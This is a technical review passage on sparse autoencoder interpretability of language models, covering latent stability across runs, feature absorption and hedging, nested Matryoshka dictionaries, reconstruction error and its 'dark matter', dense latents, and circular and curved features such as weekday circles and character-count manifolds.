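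Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent of one run had a close match in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5%. With ten billion tokens of training, the share of these unstable latents settled at about 8%.

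The unstable latents were much less important to the model than the stable ones. They fired less than half as often, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, and this still did far less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. This is reassuring about most of a dictionary, but less helpful when searching for one rare feature, since rare latents are the most likely to be missing from the next run.

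Gerasimov and colleagues also offer an explanation for part of the instability. If several features lie in the same plane, many pairs of directions span that plane equally well, and each run may settle on a different pair. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the space that the unstable latents span in one run also fits the unstable latents of other runs well. But that space is large. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the residual stream's width, compared with 80% for the stable latents. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that this explains every unstable latent.

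Stability alone doesn't make an SAE good. The older kind of SAE had almost no unstable latents in this study, but it explained 83% of the variance, while TopK explained 89% with about as many latents active. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stability either, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features. Pooling runs can give both. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the latents that recurred most often and trained it briefly, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

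A control experiment suggests that recurrence does track something in the model. When the researchers repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share of latents collapsed. Automatic explanations of the latents could still score well, so a readable description is weaker evidence of learned structure than it appears.

### No natural grain, or several resolutions?

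Leask and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, lean toward the view that concepts have no natural level of detail. One can divide scientists by field or by century, for example, and neither division is the correct one. On this view, the size of a dictionary is a practical choice, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes for each task. The number of latents is then a poor measure of a model's complexity, because researchers can raise it at will.

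The unit of text used to train an SAE is also a practical choice. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares an SAE trained on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn with an ordinary one trained on single tokens. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a description of a turn 77% of the time, but the ordinary latents were better for identifying a turn from among ten, with 95% accuracy against 74%.

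Bricken and colleagues, however, conjecture that the model's features form a hierarchy. If so, dictionaries of different sizes show the same structure at different resolutions. The full list might still contain billions of entries, but researchers could start with the coarse latents and examine finer ones only where they need more detail, as they did with base64.

If there is a correct list of features, one dictionary size should stand out. In May 2023, Anthropic proposed testing this by measuring how much information it takes to record a dictionary and its latents' strengths on the data. A larger dictionary takes more information to record, but the strengths become sparser and take less. On artificial data, the best trade-off between this total and the reconstruction error came when the dictionary had the true number of features. The team wrote that finding the same pattern in real data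 would be significant evidence for "real features". Five months later, Bricken and colleagues reported that the measure did not generally correspond to how readable or sparse the latents of their transformer were.

Latents don't split in a strict hierarchy, where every fine latent would descend from a single coarse one. Bricken and colleagues saw latents merge as well as split, and the latents that closely resemble several in the smaller GPT-2 dictionaries don't fit a tree either. Latents could still form a looser structure with crossing categories, where a blue square belongs under both "blue" and "square".

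Differences between seeds are harder to interpret. Two runs with limited room might divide different branches of the same hierarchy. If so, a latent without a match in another run of the same size should often have one in a larger or smaller dictionary. If there is no natural way to divide the features, it may have no match at any size. Paulo and Belrose matched latents between runs of equal size, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their results don't settle which explanation is right.

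The most direct evidence would come from testing whether the model uses a fine distinction. The penalty might have created the latents for "the" in physics text out of separate features for "the" and for physics, as in the blue-square example. But in a one-layer model, two separate features can only add their effects, one making words that follow "the" more likely and the other making words common in physics more likely. A dedicated feature can raise the probability of just the noun phrases that follow "the" in physics, which gives sharper predictions. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues expected some of these latents to be real. One could check by replacing such a latent's contribution with the best combination of the two broader ones and seeing whether the model's predictions get worse.

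## Why do features fail to fire where they should?

Feature splitting does little harm as long as researchers can still find all the pieces. If a latent for words that begin with L splits into one for capital L and another for lowercase, the two still cover every such word. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) described a worse outcome, in which the general latent still looks correct but doesn't fire in some of the cases it should cover. The paper called this absorption, because a more specific latent fires in place of the general one in those cases.

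### The first-letter task

To show that a latent fails to fire, we have to know where it should fire. Spelling makes this easy because it's clear which words begin with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts that listed some words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the residual stream at the new word. Each probe learns a single direction from labeled examples, and how far an activation points along that direction indicates whether the word begins with that letter.

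They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, for the latent most similar to each probe. One or two latents usually stood out, but no SAE's latents classified words as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the first-letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. SAEs with many active latents had the opposite problem.

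One SAE had a latent that fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". Instead, a latent for "short", "SHORT" and other variants fired. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from this latent, ablating it had no significant effect. The latent for "short" therefore also gave the rest of the model the information that the word begins with S.

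To measure how common this is, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted such a word as absorbed if ablating one other latent had a clearly larger effect than ablating any of the rest, and if that latent pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that were absorbed.

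Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on two other models. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or fewer active ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues later used the same task on Gemma 2 2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and found a rate of 0.49 for a common type of SAE with about 40 active latents per token. The measure probably understates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together or where the general latent still fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17, because attention has by then moved information about the first letter to the position where the model answers.

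### Why training favors the gap

Suppose a model represents the features "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'" as perpendicular directions of length 1, called s and w. The word "sand" then has the activation s, and "short" has s + w, because it also starts with S. An ideal dictionary would give each feature its own latent, so "sand" would activate one latent at strength 1 and "short" would activate two.

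A second dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well. Its latent for "short" has the direction s + w, so it reproduces the whole activation by itself. The general latent still adds s when it fires, but its encoder direction changes to s − w. Its reading on "sand" is still 1, while its reading on "short" is (s − w) · (s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0. Suppose that out of 100 tokens, eight begin with S but aren't "short", and two are "short". The strengths add up to 8 + 2 × 2 = 12 in the first dictionary and 8 + 2 × 1 = 10 in the second. Both have zero error, so training favors the second dictionary for its lower total, even though its general latent doesn't fire on "short".

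Chanin and colleagues extend this argument to every degree of absorption in between. Let δ be the share of the general direction that the specific latent carries, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). When both features are present, the general latent fires at strength 1 − δ and contributes (1 − δ)s, while the specific latent contributes w + δs. These add up to s + w for any δ, so the reconstruction stays perfect. The average total strength, which the sparsity penalty multiplies by λ, is

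P = p_general + (2 − δ) p_both

Here p_general is the probability that the general feature occurs alone, and p_both is the probability that the two occur together. P falls as δ rises, so full absorption gives the lowest penalty. The formula includes only strengths. If the penalty also includes the length of each latent's direction, the penalty for "short" under full absorption is 1.41 instead of 1. This is still less than 2, and the reduction is the same as in the blue-square example.

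The proof compares dictionaries within one family and does not show that training reaches the absorbed one. The evidence for that comes from simulations with four known features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed pattern. A version of TopK also learned it, because using one fewer latent leaves room for another.

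Under more realistic conditions, absorption can be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 in a typical case where both features were present, and did not fire when the general feature was weaker. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired at 0.67.

Such gaps are hard to notice because researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the text on which it fires, and every word they read for the S latent does begin with S. Absorption also makes the model look more complicated than it is. The probe shows that a single direction tracks whether a word begins with S, but describing this with latents requires the general latent plus every specific latent that has absorbed part of its role. Chanin and colleagues warn that circuits built from latents may therefore need many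 more parts.

### Smaller dictionaries mix features together

Narrower dictionaries may have less absorption, but they have a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When an SAE has too few latents to give each of two correlated features its own, it mixes part of the feature that lacks a latent into the other feature's latent.

An example with a single latent shows why. Suppose "starts with S" occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with "short" on another 10%. A latent that points exactly along the "starts with S" direction reconstructs everything except the "short" feature, so its average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17° toward "short" adds a small error on the other S words but recovers part of "short", and the average error falls to 0.07, even though the latent is now a worse detector of either feature. A stronger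 sparsity penalty does not help, because the tilted latent fires no more often than the original.

Hedging can occur between correlated features even when neither implies the other. If two features fire together less often than chance, the latent for one tilts away from the direction of the other. The researchers expect hedging to be the norm, because most features in a language model probably correlate with some others and even very large dictionaries miss some features.

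They tested this on Gemma 2 2B with SAEs of 128 to 65,536 latents. They added 64 latents to each SAE and continued training, and also trained a copy without the additions on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of the directions that the new latents now cover. The old latents did lose some of these directions, most strongly in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and the effect was still above zero at 65,536. In one example, a new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most concerned "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used in such links.

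So absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks. One can't avoid both by choosing the right size.

### Nested dictionaries

The main repair so far changes the loss instead. Bussmann and colleagues train a Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, which contains several dictionaries of increasing size. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 the next, and so on up to 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

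L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary includes the S latent but not the latent for "short". On the word "short", that dictionary's squared error is 1 if the S latent fires, because only w is missing, and 2 if it doesn't fire. The loss now rises when the general latent fails to fire, even though the full dictionary could compensate.

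At about 40 active latents per token, this reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. A Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. It also did better on two tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, that check whether researchers can remove one concept without disturbing others. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAE's scores mostly improved or held steady, while those of other types often fell. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

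Hedging is a less visible drawback of Matryoshka SAEs. Their inner dictionaries are narrow, so the latents in them mix in parts of features that the dictionaries lack. Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption and hedging push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions, since absorption subtracts the specific feature and hedging adds it. In a toy model, they made the two nearly cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs that gave each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests. They don't expect this to remove either fault completely, because different features may need different weights.

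Nested training may also lose detail. *HiPACE* (2026) analyzes a simplified case in which the general latent is already in place, so a specific latent fires only if it reduces error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. Under these assumptions, the cutoff is stricter than in an ordinary SAE, and weak distinctions disappear sooner. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that different runs still find different latents even with nesting.

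Much of the evidence about absorption still comes from spelling, an unusual kind of feature. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts. It also detects partial absorption by measuring how much of a feature other latents supply when the main ones don't fully capture it.

### Latents as detectors

If a latent corresponds to a concept, it should detect that concept well, even in unfamiliar text. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful intent in user prompts. They trained detectors on one set of harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on others. These included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for a dangerous prompt to be repeated in capital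 letters.

A linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe combining about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had lost relevant information before anyone selected latents.

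The latents did help the team notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. But the team had hoped for much more from SAEs, and partly because of these results, it made SAE research a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. With plentiful data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. It also brought no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes when training labels were wrong or the test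 text differed from the training text.

Overall, SAE probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use latents from every token in the prompt instead of just the last one. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every token too. Earlier successes of SAE probes may have depended on comparing them with weak baselines.

One of their failures resembles absorption. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Another latent may have covered the French cases, or this latent may have represented only the English phrase and been described too broadly. Either way, someone who relied on the description would have missed the French text.

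Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that we can learn little about SAEs in particular from such tests. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might generalize no better than an ordinary probe, which has the advantage of training directly on labeled examples of the concept. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggests the SAE lacks the right concepts. Marks's objection seems right about what to expect from a perfect SAE, but it doesn't explain why even a probe on the full reconstruction did worse.

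### Paraphrases

A description of what a model is processing should also stay roughly the same when someone paraphrases a sentence. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five small open models, using SAEs and transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation. They took the 20 most active latents before and after a paraphrase, then divided the number of latents in both sets by the number in at least one. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0.5 if they share about 13 of the 20.

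After the researchers replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap for GPT-2's SAE was 0.27 at the worst layer (eight or nine shared latents). When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was 0.05 (about two shared latents). Ladner and Althoff report these results as drops of 73% and 95%, but they are the worst among nine combinations of model and stand-in. Averaged over layers, the overlap for Gemma 2 2B's SAEs was 0.78 after the synonym swap (about 17 shared latents) and 0.54 after the rephrasing (about 14). Even these changes are large for anyone who wants to monitor a model by reading its top latents.

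Absorption could account for some of this. If "short" activates only its own latent, replacing it with "small" turns that latent off and the general S latent on, even though the first letter is the same. Ladner and Althoff did not measure absorption, however, and they suggest that latents might also change because the model itself processes the two sentences differently. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements, and an accurate stand-in should reflect such changes.

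They also retrained one of GPT-2's SAEs to stay accurate over a whole region of activations around each sentence. This lowered the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90% and cut its average number of active latents by 81%, to about 14. Yet they could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the region for only two or three of the original top 20 latents. They attribute this mostly to the sensitivity of GPT-2 itself. The typical overlap could be much higher, because the guarantee must hold for every activation in the region, including some that perhaps no actual paraphrase would produce.

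### The objective or the approach?

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these faults come from a shortsighted training objective rather than a fundamental limit. For absorption, the evidence supports this. The proof derives absorption from the sparsity penalty, and changing the loss removed about 90% of it on the first-letter task without changing the model. The probe could also find the first letter in the activations where the feature failed to fire, so the gaps were in the dictionary's description.

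Hedging is harder to blame on a particular loss. Any method that minimizes squared error with too few latents can reduce its error by mixing correlated features, and nobody knows how many latents would be enough. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a follow-up to the 113-task comparison, suggests that reconstruction loss may itself be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. The Matryoshka results fit this, since those SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse but separate concepts better.

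It is less clear that fixing either fault would make latents much more useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE, including Matryoshka, and found that newer types did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bussmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that Matryoshka SAEs were better at classification than the standard version of the same SAE. The two results may be compatible, because Bussmann and colleagues used one latent per task, while Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used 16. A probe with 16 latents can include the one for "short" as well as the one for S, so it can still detect the S when the S latent fails to fire. If that is the explanation, fixing absorption would mainly help people who use a single latent as a detector and do little for probes that combine many.

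## How much do the dictionaries leave unexplained?

Absorption and hedging distort the part of an activation that a dictionary reproduces. Every dictionary also fails to reproduce some part, called the reconstruction error, and researchers have no latents to interpret for it. Larger dictionaries have so far removed some of this error, but each further reduction has required a much larger increase in size. The remaining error may be of a different kind that larger dictionaries would not remove.

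### Measuring the remainder

The simplest measure compares the error with how much the activations vary in the first place:

unexplained variance = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1.

This measure counts every direction equally, but a model may rely heavily on a direction in which its activations vary little. Researchers therefore also replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and record how much the loss rises. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) for a dictionary of 16 million latents that they had trained on GPT-4. The dictionary eliminated 98.2% of the loss increase that comes from setting the activation to zero, a high score on the usual measure, loss recovery.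 But with the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

An example with invented numbers shows how both figures can be true. Suppose the loss in a family of models follows

L = 1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.15)

where C is a model's training compute as a fraction of the largest model's. The largest model has a loss of 2.0, and a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss of about 2.12. If a dictionary raises the largest model's loss from 2.0 to 2.12, it has therefore cancelled the benefit of 90% of the training compute. Now suppose that setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 9.0. The dictionary's score is (9.0 − 2.12) / (9.0 − 2.0), or 98%. A dictionary that raised the loss to 2.30 would still score 96%, though that is the loss of a model with a hundredth of the compute.

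A high score is easy to get because the baseline, a model with a zeroed activation, is barely a language model. Most of the gap in loss between it and GPT-4 comes from common patterns that far weaker models also learn. The abilities that distinguish a strong model from a weaker one change the average loss very little, so a stand-in could lose most of them and still score well. This also means that a given rise in loss can reflect more damage in a stronger model.

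The compute figure doesn't mean that the dictionary has found 10% of GPT-4's features, because slight errors in every feature could raise the loss as much as missing some features entirely. Converting loss to compute also requires an accurate scaling curve, which is hard to get for most models. Finally, the figure covers only one layer. Studying how latents in several layers interact requires inserting several dictionaries, and their errors can compound.

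*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), which repeats the GPT-4 figure, adapts the language model to the dictionary to narrow the gap. The adapted model may be easier to study, but its smaller gap is little evidence of how well the dictionary explains the original model.

Researchers also don't understand everything that a dictionary reproduces. Gao and colleagues automatically generated simple token patterns to describe when each latent of a GPT-2 dictionary fires, then ran the model on activations simulated from those patterns. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a table of which token tends to follow which, but the simulated activations lost most of what the dictionary had reproduced. The patterns could only describe short sequences of tokens, so richer explanations would presumably do better.

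### What a smaller error would cost

Gao and colleagues also measured how the error of GPT-4 dictionaries fell as they spent more compute on training them. Their fit was

unexplained variance = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the dictionary's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 0.09 is an irreducible term, meaning that it remains however much compute one spends.

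For a dictionary trained with a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the total is 0.237, of which 0.147 is reducible. Halving just the reducible term takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times as much compute. Halving the total means cutting the reducible term to 0.029, which takes about 290 million times as much compute, or nearly 3,000 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Once the total is below 0.18, no amount of compute can halve it, because 0.09 is irreducible.

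These numbers extrapolate far beyond the experiments, so they are more useful as a warning about the trend than as a forecast. The floor also depends on the dictionary's settings. In a separate fit for dictionaries trained to convergence, it is about 0.20 with 32 active latents per token and 0.16 with 512. Allowing more active latents lowers the error but lengthens the description of each token.

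Gao and colleagues had not been sure that there should be a floor, but including one made the fit much better. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. Noise would leave nothing more to explain, but explaining other kinds of structure would require a method other than dictionaries.

With this method, larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

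### Dark matter

Researchers call the unexplained part "dark matter". To find out what it consists of, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of it they could predict from the original activation. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and fitted a table of weights B so that Bx came as close as possible to the error. This splits each activation into three parts:

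x = x̂ + Bx + r

Here x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of x, Bx is the part of the error that is a linear function of x, and r is the remaining, nonlinear part.

On activations held out from the fit, the linear part explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. A linear fit predicted the size of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. The researchers infer that dictionaries mostly fail to learn certain large groups of directions. This locates some of the missing information, but the matrix B doesn't explain it, because its entries are no more meaningful than the model's own weights.

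Dictionary size affected the two parts differently. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, the fit was

unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of latents. Each ninefold increase in W halves the reducible term. The nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122 across all the sizes tested. If both trends continue, even an unlimited dictionary would leave 0.186 unexplained, and about two thirds of that would be nonlinear.

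Engels and colleagues suspected that the nonlinear part of the error contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn than the linear part does. To test this, they trained a new dictionary on each part. The nonlinear part's dictionary left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences were in the expected direction but modest. A better method of choosing latent strengths lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

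The nonlinear part of the error also matters to the model's predictions. When the researchers restored each part separately, each improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The apparent floor on the nonlinear part may not exist in every layer, since in some others this part seemed to shrink as dictionaries grew, although there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

### Are the errors worse than random ones?

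Even a small reconstruction error could remove information that the model's predictions depend on. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compared the effect of replacing activations in GPT-2 with their reconstructions to the effect of replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. If only the size of the error mattered, both replacements should change the predictions equally. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed them 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence.

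Reconstructions tend to be slightly shorter than the originals, but this didn't cause the gap, since changing only the length had almost no effect. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, so it didn't come from errors accumulating across the text. It varied widely between tokens, with many reconstructions doing about as little damage as random errors and others doing far more.

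Comparing dictionary errors with random errors of the same size may be unfair to dictionaries. If a model uses only some of the directions available to it, most of a random error falls along unused directions and does no harm. A reader of Gurnee's post argued that the result might even count in favor of dictionaries, because an error along real feature directions should affect the model more than one spread over all directions. Follow-up work supports part of this objection. Engels and colleagues report that the excess damage disappeared when researchers changed the baseline to moving the activation along the difference between two real activations. The errors therefore seem no worse than other realistic changes. They still change the model's predictions, though, and random noise of the same size is a poor guide to how much.

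### Latents that are nearly always on

One cause Gurnee suggested is that some information is present at nearly every token, while dictionaries favor latents that rarely fire. For example, GPT-2's representation of a token's position takes up about 20 dimensions. Describing it accurately could take 20 active latents on every token, in addition to those needed for the text's meaning.

Some dictionary latents fire very often, and researchers long suspected that these were faults of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the model's activations and trained a new dictionary on what remained, which had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents,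 the new dictionary still had dense ones, so dense latents reflect something in the activations.

Many latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative. Counting latents therefore overstates the number of parts, since each pair describes a single line.

The researchers could say what many of these latents do. Some track how far the token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others, in a late layer, make words that start with a particular letter more or less likely. One of these fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. Another group has little direct effect on which token comes next but affects the confidence of the model's predictions. At least one of these works largely through the rescaling step that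 transformers apply to the residual stream.

A fourth group of latents is harder to catalogue because their apparent meaning changes from text to text. In one text, a pair of latents seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. The researchers pushed the model toward one latent and had an AI judge compare the continuation with examples of text on which each latent had fired. The judge was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 71% when they came from other texts. The pair may have an abstract meaning that nobody has identified. Sun and colleagues suggest that it may instead track the current topic, much as a variable in a program can hold different values, in which case no fixed label would be correct for either latent.

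Anthropic reported in April 2025 that it had plausible interpretations for six of the ten most frequently active latents in a transcoder with 30 million latents. These latents did not form opposite pairs. This need not contradict findings of such pairs, because a transcoder describes transformations rather than activations, but it means that the pairing depends partly on the tool.

### Features that are not single directions

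Each latent has a single direction, but some of what dictionaries miss or break up might be features with more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines such a feature as one that can't be split into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude roughly fail this test because they can vary independently. Dog breeds fail because a dog usually has only one. A position on a circle passes because its horizontal coordinate limits its vertical coordinate to two values, and both are nonzero at most points.

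To search for examples, the researchers grouped latents with similar directions and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the correct order. To test whether larger models use these circles, the researchers asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved a day's position on the circle to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

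A circle in the activations does not prove that a model calculates with it. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but got only 8 of the 49 questions right. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites recent work that found Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

Numbers have a more elaborate shape. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent them as a generalized helix. A number's position combines a part that grows steadily with its value and parts that go around circles of different periods. On a circle of period 10, each step is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. To add 7 and 5, the angles are summed to 432°, which is the same position as 72°. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. A circle of period 100 gives the last two digits in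 the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm and conjecture that it is more accurate than adding positions along a line, because the models' linear representation of numbers is noisy.

### Counting characters on a curve

The most detailed example comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. The model receives tokens and can't see the layout, so it has to count the characters in the line so far, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

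They averaged the residual stream at each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A straight line would have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, while a perpendicular direction for each count would use 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise in which nearby counts have similar representations and distant ones do not.

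The model represents the line's width with a similar curve. An attention head rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the head attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Later in the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

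When the researchers ablated the six-dimensional subspace, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the representation of one count with that of another changed whether the model ended the line. These interventions are stronger evidence than a good probe would be. The model does not store the count along a single direction, but a linear probe might have suggested that it does, because it could predict the count almost perfectly.

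In a dictionary of ten million latents, ten describe this curve. Each fires over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. Mixing neighboring latents closely reproduces the 150 averages, apart from slight kinks.

### Can one curve use up a dictionary?

A dictionary has room for ten latents, but training might keep using more to make the approximation smoother. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. Suppose a curved feature occurs on 10% of tokens, and one more latent would lower its error by 0.001. The average gain per token is 0.0001. A latent for a separate feature that occurs once in a million tokens might remove an error of 1, for an average gain of 0.000001. The gain from the curved feature is 100 times larger, so training gives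 it the extra latent and leaves the rare feature without one.

Their model assumes that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the error on a feature with n latents falls as n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, the number of features found grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

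With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents learns only five times as many features. In a simulation with one curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned about 3 million features because nearly all the other latents were used on the curved one.

These values of α and β are plausible. The frequencies of latents in public Gemma dictionaries suggest an α between about 0.5 and 0.7, though absorption and splitting may distort that estimate. Dictionaries trained on artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions had a β of about 0.05 and kept improving up to at least 10,000 latents.

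But all points on those spheres had the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, as it does for the weekday circle, the error stopped falling once a feature had about two latents per dimension. The dictionary then represented the space with a positive and a negative latent for each axis. They also searched the Gemma dictionaries for latents that point in nearly the same direction, as latents covering the same curve should. They found few, and in one dictionary they examined closely, the near-duplicates had partners that never fired.

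Curves can use up a dictionary in principle, but so far there is little sign that they do so in language models. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, partly because they don't know how winding curves behave. The character count is one such curve, and it takes up only ten latents, fewer than two per dimension, even in a dictionary of ten million, although these latents cover the curve in overlapping stretches and don't follow its axes. Gurnee and colleagues found similar latents in dictionaries of other sizes, with some splitting by line width.

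### One object or many latents?

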